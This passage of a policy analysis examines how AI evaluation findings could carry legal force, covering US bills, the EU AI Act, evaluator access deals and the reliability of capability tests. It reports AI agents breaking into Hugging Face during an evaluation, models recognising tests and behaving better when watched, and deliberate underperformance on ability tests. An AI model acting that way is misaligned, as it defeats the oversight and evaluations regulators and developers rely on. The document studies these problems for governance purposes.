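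Outsiders can hold evaluators and officials to their published methods. Murphy relied heavily on the vaccine committee's own charter and its written plan for choosing members, and he faulted the department for departing from them without explanation. In 2015 the rating agency S&P agreed to pay the SEC $58 million, partly because it had published one method for rating commercial mortgage securities and used another. Without a published method, the SEC would have found it much harder to prove wrongdoing.

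Taking the choice of evaluator away from the applicant addresses the conflict that Jiang and his colleagues measured. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress asked the SEC to consider having a board assign a rating agency to each new security, but the SEC has not adopted such a system. State insurance regulators did something similar from 2009, when they began paying the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock to estimate losses on the mortgage securities that insurers held. In "Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking" (2013), Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found no sign that the two firms had skewed their estimates to favor their own investments. But the regulators had changed the capital rule at the same time, so that it required little capital beyond what would cover the losses the firms expected. By 2012 insurers needed less than $4 billion of capital for these securities, compared with about $19 billion under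 the old rule.

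## AI evaluation bodies in current law and pending bills

Government evaluators of AI models have not gained the legal force that the vaccine committee and the rating agencies did, and in most countries they are still only advisers. If American or British testers found that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, that finding alone would not stop the developer from releasing it. The European Union gives some evaluators more power, and members of Congress have proposed several ways to do the same in the United States.

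### What an official evaluation triggers today

The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models and writes voluntary guidelines. The Biden administration launched it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted that Congress had never formally authorised the center. It therefore depends on developers to let it test their models. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) put its funding at $15 million a year.

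President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary review before release. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a developer may give federal agencies access to a powerful model for up to 30 days, and the government will use classified benchmarks of cyber capability to decide which models qualify. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The review is weaker than optional consultation because the government has no licensing decision for the evaluation to inform. Early access can still help agencies repair their own networks before attackers get hold of the model.

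In September 2026 AI companies and the President signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, as borrowers hire rating agencies, and no law requires them to act on a bad audit.

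Export law may already give some test results legal force. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The report comes from a small news site and is unconfirmed elsewhere. If it is accurate, the department restricted the models' export because of a finding about their safeguards, without any statute on AI evaluation.

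The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, within a ministry in 2023. It tests models that developers agree to share, often before release, and can warn the developer or ministers about what it finds. Because Britain does not license AI models, the institute has no role in legal decisions like that of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which the Home Secretary must consult before changing a drug's class.

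### The European Union's panel and its certifiers

The EU's 2024 AI Act allows a panel of scientists to issue warnings about the most capable models, and allows certification companies to block some narrower products.

The European Commission selects the independent experts on the scientific panel. Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets the panel send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough for the Act's stricter rules. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model itself, and ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026.

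An alert is advisory. The Commission can ignore it, and can also investigate without one. Under the *Pfizer* judgment on antibiotics in animal feed, an EU institution that rejects its scientists' opinion must give reasons of a scientific standard comparable to that of the opinion. But that case concerned a ban, which a company could challenge in court. If the Commission does nothing about an alert, it is much harder to identify a decision that anyone could challenge.

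The certifiers, which the Act calls notified bodies, are mostly private companies that national authorities have approved. They assess "high-risk" systems, such as software for identifying people by their faces or AI in a medical device. Where the law requires their certificate, the product cannot lawfully go on sale without it, which gives the certifiers a veto. No public regulator has to make a further decision before the sale.

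Under the EU AI Act, many high-risk products are never reviewed by an outside certifier. A company that makes a biometric system can assess it internally if it follows the EU's official technical standards in full. Developers of systems for hiring staff or scoring borrowers also assess their own work. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the certification that already applies to those products. A manufacturer that needs a certificate chooses and pays its certifier, so certifiers have the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies. Public authorities can withdraw a certifier's approval, which gives certifiers a reason to be careful.

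The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The proposal did not change the panel's right to send alerts.

### Audits under state law

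California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that only the Illinois law requires outside audits, which Mondaq describes as annual. The California and New York laws rely mainly on developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. None of the three requires a state's permission before release, so a state cannot withhold a licence because of a bad audit, though the audit can embarrass the company or help a state attorney general build a case. Several federal proposals would override these laws.

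### What the pending proposals would attach to a finding

No federal bill of this kind had become law by early December 2026. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release, according to MeriTalk. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in November. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also give the NSA early access to models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main House proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July. It relies on private evaluators licensed by the government. Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).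 Senators are negotiating another draft, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its reported terms.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | What a bad result triggers | Who decides | Time limit | If the government is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release | NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Release may go ahead |
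| Secure A.I. Development Act | NSA | Voluntary guidance | Developer | Access at least 21 days before release | Release may go ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers that Commerce licenses | A written answer from the developer; referral to the Commerce Secretary if the danger is imminent | Commerce Secretary | 72 hours for a referral, none for the Secretary's response | The model stays in use |
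| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators that register with Commerce | A report to Commerce if the danger is imminent | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | 72 hours for the report | The model stays in use |
| Senate draft | Still in dispute | A possible block on release | The government, subject to challenge in court | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Under the four proposals whose terms are known, a model can go ahead if the government does nothing, whereas a concert hall that needs a fire report must stay shut until the report arrives. This protects developers from delay, but the public bears the risk if the evaluators are short of staff.

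### Review by the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release, and do so again after a substantial modification. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

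Those recommendations have similar legal force to the conditions that the Secretary of the Interior can attach to a dam licence. But FERC still weighs the whole dam project, including its benefits, before it grants the licence, whereas the NSA's conditions would largely determine the outcome under Gottheimer's bill. An agency that advises on security would therefore also decide how much commercial value a developer must give up for security, which is a value judgement.

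If the review runs late, the developer may release the model anyway, much as deemed adoption works in euro-area bank licensing. The NSA could guard against a missed deadline by issuing recommendations before it finishes the review. But the most capable models will probably take longest to test, so reviews are most likely to run late for the models that matter most. Congress could reduce the problem by funding the reviewers properly, or by letting them pause the deadline while a developer withholds information.

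Gottheimer mainly argues that voluntary testing cannot replace a national security review. He also said at a November event that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances for the job. That is plausible for weapons, where evaluators need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he denied that the bill was about "stopping AI or stifling innovation".

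Opponents worry about speed. In *'I'm not a doomer'*, a Reuters interview article in The Straits Times, Representative Roger Williams, a Texas Republican, said he would start by letting companies compete. Other opponents argue that any American restriction helps China. The NSA is also an awkward judge because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so it might prefer to study a new hacking ability before asking a developer to remove it. Its reasons would often be secret. Congress gave applicants for dam licences a hearing on disputed facts, and a developer facing a costly recommendation would have good reason to ask for a similar hearing.

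Warner's July bill is much less strict. It would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then send guidance "to inform voluntary vendor actions". This is compulsory consultation, but the duty to consult falls on the company rather than a regulator. Developers would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day for withholding access but no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

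The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to develop tests to determine which capabilities pose a serious risk. Because the bill defines a frontier model by such capabilities, the board's tests would probably influence which companies have to hand over their weights. The board's members would include experts from AI companies. They would have to disclose their financial ties and stay out of votes that would directly benefit them or their employers.

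In September Warner tried to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would set up an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models. He asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Warner argues for access before release because waiting to look back after an incident is too late.

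### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to license "independent verification organizations". A developer would need a verifier only if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

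If the verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. A developer that fails to respond faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill has no express penalty for responding but rejecting the advice. However, the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might make some corrections compulsory.

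The bill requires the company to answer, much as American financial regulators must, but places no matching duty on the Commerce Secretary. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, for possible use of an emergency power to suspend the model. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary's response and does not require the Secretary to give reasons for not acting. The Secretary's reports to Congress, due at least twice a year, must cover every order but not referrals that led to no order. State attorneys general who sign up could receive some referrals, which would be a partial check. Financial regulators have 90 days to explain a refusal, and requiring the Secretary to explain within a much shorter deadline would fill the gap.

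The bill also requires verifiers to go beyond factual findings. A model achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A verifier can measure how often a model gives useful answers about making a pathogen, but the verifier's engineers have no special authority on whether the model's help with medicine or programming justifies that danger. The verdict would therefore be a recommendation based partly on a factual finding. This matters less while the Secretary is free to reject the verdict, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later made the verdict binding.

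A developer chooses its own verifier, so a strict one may lose business. But the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This exception gives verifiers a reason to put their doubts in writing. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

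Under the emergency power, the Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a fresh finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can bring ten years in prison. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds.

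This division of roles would probably satisfy the Supreme Court's rules on who may exercise federal power, because the Senate confirms the Commerce Secretary and the verifiers only report their findings. The new Under Secretary's position is less secure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the definitions creates the office that must write all the rules.

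Supporters value the bill's outside checks. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for improvements. In a release from Representative Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a fifty-state patchwork. The bill also applies to models that a company uses only internally, which release licences would not cover.

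Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, argues that the bill would give the government a lot of information but let it act only on large events. Developers would have to report incidents such as stolen weights or a model deceiving them, but the emergency power requires an imminent catastrophe. The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and allows the Under Secretary to raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with fewer calculations than that, the verifiers could have no role in evaluating it.

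### Overriding the states

The fight over the FRONTIER Act has been mostly about state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft by the same sponsors would have blocked states for three years from regulating model development. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets.

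In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the bill's override clause and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The override would matter most in Illinois. The federal verifiers would cover only the very largest developers, though the bill would also require a yearly compliance audit of developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

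On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws, making the federal rules a minimum. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that no new text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. It cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump can veto what they pass, so losing the bill's Republican author could outweigh the benefit of the stronger text.

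### Orders from a judge or a department

Anthropic's draft has a similar reporting rule and a much weaker emergency power. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review developers regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

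The argument for requiring a judge's approval before a suspension is that a Commerce Secretary might use a safety power to punish a company for other reasons. A suspended developer could lose customers within days, long before it won a case. But a model that is copying itself to other computers could spread further before a court held a hearing. A 24-hour limit, with automatic approval if the judge has not ruled by then, would allow judicial review without letting a slow court block the suspension. The law on seizing failing financial companies has a similar rule.

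The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it would not require evaluators to be licensed. Anthropic admitted that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company would be subject to the rules it was drafting, which is a reason to read the thresholds closely. Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed so far has reached those thresholds.

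The Senate negotiators' draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block the release of some unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The senators still disagree about who should run the tests. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks were at a standstill in late September. Without a text, it is unclear whether a test result would bind the government or only inform it.

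The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, hardly involves evaluators. If a serious incident occurred, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down its AI system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation in July 2026. The bill might not cover a similar breach, because the incident must happen outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast.

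### Licences for models

Some earlier bills came nearer to requiring approval. In 2024 five U.S. senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* describes an office of 50 technical experts, led by a Senate-confirmed official, that would review whether advanced models had adequate safeguards. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the AI Risk Evaluation Act. According to ARI, it would require developers to send information to the Department of Energy before deploying an advanced model. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), mainly because the government would learn more about what companies were building.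 A company could meet the bill's condition for release by disclosing the required information, whatever its test results.

Researchers have made the fuller case for licensing. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues argued in "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, with licences as one way to enforce them. Their argument is strongest for models with downloadable weights, since an emergency order cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale went further in "Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence" (2024), proposing to treat high-risk systems as unlawful until the developer had justified them. Under that rule, a system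 would stay off the market if the regulator did not act.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers draw on "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" (2019), by Jack Clark (later a co-founder of Anthropic) and Gillian Hadfield. The paper proposed that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, and that companies be required to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. The private regulators would make and enforce rules, whereas the bill's verifiers would only assess and recommend. American courts are divided over how much enforcement power a private horse-racing authority may have, which gives Congress a practical reason to prefer the weaker version.

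Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues set out the main objections to licensing in "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" (2024). A licensing office needs workable criteria and staff who can apply them, and governments may have neither. Compliance costs can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. Licensing could still begin with the few developers that the FRONTIER Act already singles out. That would partly address the objection about competition, but not the one about criteria.

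A ban also needs criteria for which systems it covers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency was in place. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the traits that define such a system, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Someone would have to test for each of these capabilities, and whoever ran the tests would have a large influence on whether a model was legal.

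## Whether AI capability findings can carry legal force

A legislature that wants to give an AI evaluator's work legal force has to decide which of the evaluator's statements should be binding. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions about growing viruses and it answers 130 correctly. The evaluator's report might contain a measurement (the model scored 65 per cent), a classification (that is above the 60 per cent threshold for a high-risk model) and a judgement (the risk is unacceptable, so the developer should not release the model).

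The measurement is the closest of these to a drug's pharmacology, because anyone with the same model, questions and marking scheme can repeat the test. The classification is more like "accepted medical use" in the marijuana dispute, because somebody had to choose the threshold, and a threshold of 70 per cent would have reversed the label. Unless the law sets the threshold in advance, the evaluators choose it. The judgement is like the final decision on a licence, because it involves weighing the danger against the model's benefits.

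### How firm the measurements are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurement of their abilities. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

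Capability tests become outdated quickly when models improve fast. In February, METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that models had nearly exhausted even its expanded set of tasks. The November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, which are harder to mark. In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

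The horizons also depend on estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true horizon of a model reported at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. If a statute required approval for models above 40 hours, nobody could be sure whether it covered that model.

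Work inside AI companies gives lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code to run finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what models can do in practice. OpenAI and METR used different tasks, so OpenAI's figures do not refute METR's. A careful drafter would still make a score binding only as a finding about how the model performed on the test, and leave open what it implies about the model's abilities in practice.

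Biology has the same gap between test results and real-world performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about four people) finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the internet group.

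So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the team that ran the trial, reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps, although the difference was not statistically significant. On computer-based tests, by contrast, novices with AI beat trained experts on several benchmarks, according to Scale Labs, which ran that study with the biosecurity group SecureBio and university researchers. A law based on the computer test might therefore have covered models that a law based on the laboratory test would have missed.

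Unlike drugs, AI systems can also recognise a test and change their behaviour. METR wrote in February that AI systems usually know when they are being tested and behave better when they do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI that showed how awareness of oversight changes a model's behaviour. This mainly undermines tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it would sabotage its developer. But a capable model could also deliberately underperform on a test of ability, and METR has built monitors to look for that. METR is considering more realistic simulations and tools that detect when a model is reasoning about being tested, but it does not know whether sufficiently realistic simulations are feasible.

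### Disputed thresholds

A classification can be uncertain even when the measurements are good, as a threshold Anthropic set for itself shows. The company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI.) In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it let METR check that claim.

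After eleven weeks of work, METR's researchers estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' report, thought the threshold had already been crossed. The estimate is just below two, and the interval extends well to either side.

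Whether the threshold was crossed depends as much on its wording as on the data. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, so if only AI's share counts, the figure drops to roughly 1.7. The test scores also cover well-specified tasks, which may not be what Anthropic meant by progress. An evaluator with binding power would have had to settle both questions, neither of which is scientific.

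Anthropic's classification in biology leaves even more to interpretation. The company has two thresholds, a lower one for help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. It had already treated an earlier model as reaching the lower threshold, but in November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. If he is right, a finding that one model is below the threshold is weak evidence about its successor, and a regulator bound by that finding might discover the jump only after release.

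### What evaluators may see and publish

A regulator has little reason to trust a finding if the company being evaluated controlled the evidence. Developers currently decide how much access outside evaluators get, and the terms vary widely.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval and that Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. SecureBio, which has less access and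 does narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs the company's permission to publish.

METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research came out three weeks later under terms that favoured the company more. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's main conclusions largely on trust.

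OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The agreements that the company announced on 16 November are narrower:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to subvert their developers' control | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
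| Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| METR | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment planned | METR sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

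Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

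OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, as it did in September to get time to fix problems before they became public, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use. But if the regulator also has to wait, it may not see the finding until the model is on sale.

Financial conflicts of interest are a smaller concern for AI evaluators than they were for credit rating agencies. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and on-site equipment, and Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no stake in the company. But an evaluator that upsets a developer could lose access to its models, much as a rating agency that upset a bank could lose its fees. A statutory right of access would remove that threat. The statute could also require that the regulator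 receive the full report while the public gets a redacted copy. Transluce already gives an unredacted version to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a company's own board is no substitute for a public authority.

Even with good access, evaluators can struggle with the volume of material. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated and had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers.

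### A hypothetical test with known error rates

A hypothetical example shows how far a regulator could rely on a test result even if the evaluators were fully independent. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
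| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 flagged models, 80 (64 per cent) are dangerous, compared with 20 of the 875 cleared models (about 2 per cent).

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only 1 per cent of models were dangerous, the same test would flag 8 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, so only 14 per cent of flagged models would be dangerous. If 10 per cent were dangerous, but half of those the test would otherwise catch recognised the test and behaved well enough to pass, the share of cleared models that are dangerous would rise from about 2 per cent to nearly 7. Nobody knows these rates with any confidence for real AI tests, because measuring them would require a large set of models whose danger had been established in some other way.

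### Letting a failure bind while a pass stays advisory

The law could give the two results of an imperfect test different force. If a model failed, the regulator could not allow its release until the developer fixed the problem or got the result overturned, but if it passed, the regulator could still refuse. American drug law is similarly one-sided, since HHS can stop DEA from controlling a drug but cannot make DEA control one.

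In the example, a pass is right 98 per cent of the time and a failure only 64 per cent, so the argument for giving more force to a failure depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Blocking all 125 flagged models stops 80 dangerous ones and delays 45 safe ones. Ignoring any benefits the dangerous models would have brought, this is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 0.56 times as much harm (45/80) as wrongly blocking a safe one. Almost anyone who worries about biological weapons would agree that it does, so a binding rule takes little choice away from the regulator.

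Blocking all 875 cleared models would be worthwhile only if a dangerous release did at least 43 times as much harm (855/20) as a wrongful block. Reasonable people could disagree about the actual ratio of harms, which is higher for models that people can download and keep. Deciding whether to license a model that has passed is therefore mostly a value judgement, which an accountable official should make.

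The evidence is also stronger for a finding that a model has a capability than for a finding that it lacks one. If a model has written a working attack on a computer system, evaluators have shown that it can. If it has not, they may have prompted it badly or given it too little time, or it may have recognised the test and held back. A binding pass would also prevent the regulator from acting on evidence from elsewhere, such as a report from an employee or an incident abroad.

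### Objections to a binding failure

Developers would object first to the cost. In the example, more than a third of the blocked models are safe, and a delay of a few months is expensive when competitors' models improve so quickly. Requiring a model to fail a second test before it is blocked would reduce these errors. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 97 per cent of blocked models would be dangerous. But the number of dangerous models that got through would rise from 20 to 36. A quick hearing on disputed facts, as in dam licensing, would reduce safety less, though it would need judges who understood the evaluations.

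Binding force would also encourage developers to tune their models to the test. Credit ratings had the same weakness, since banks learned how to get high ratings from each agency's model. Developers could train on similar questions until the score fell below the threshold, or submit slightly different versions until one passed. If a dangerous model had a 20 per cent chance of passing each attempt, and the errors were independent, it would have about a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A statute could reduce this by keeping the questions secret and counting every attempt. Developers might also stop looking for dangers themselves, or stop inviting evaluators in, if anything found could block a release. Most evaluators' access is now voluntary, so a legislature that makes failures binding has to make access compulsory too.

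Thresholds would go out of date quickly. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. A limit that singled out the most capable model in January might catch every new model by December, including many that posed no unusual danger. A fixed set of questions would stop distinguishing between models once they all answered nearly every question. Congress could let an agency revise the thresholds through public rulemaking, but ordinary rulemaking is slow, and the marijuana dispute shows how much suspicion a mid-case change of test attracts. Scheduled reviews every six months, with the old threshold in force until a new one replaces it, would attract less suspicion.

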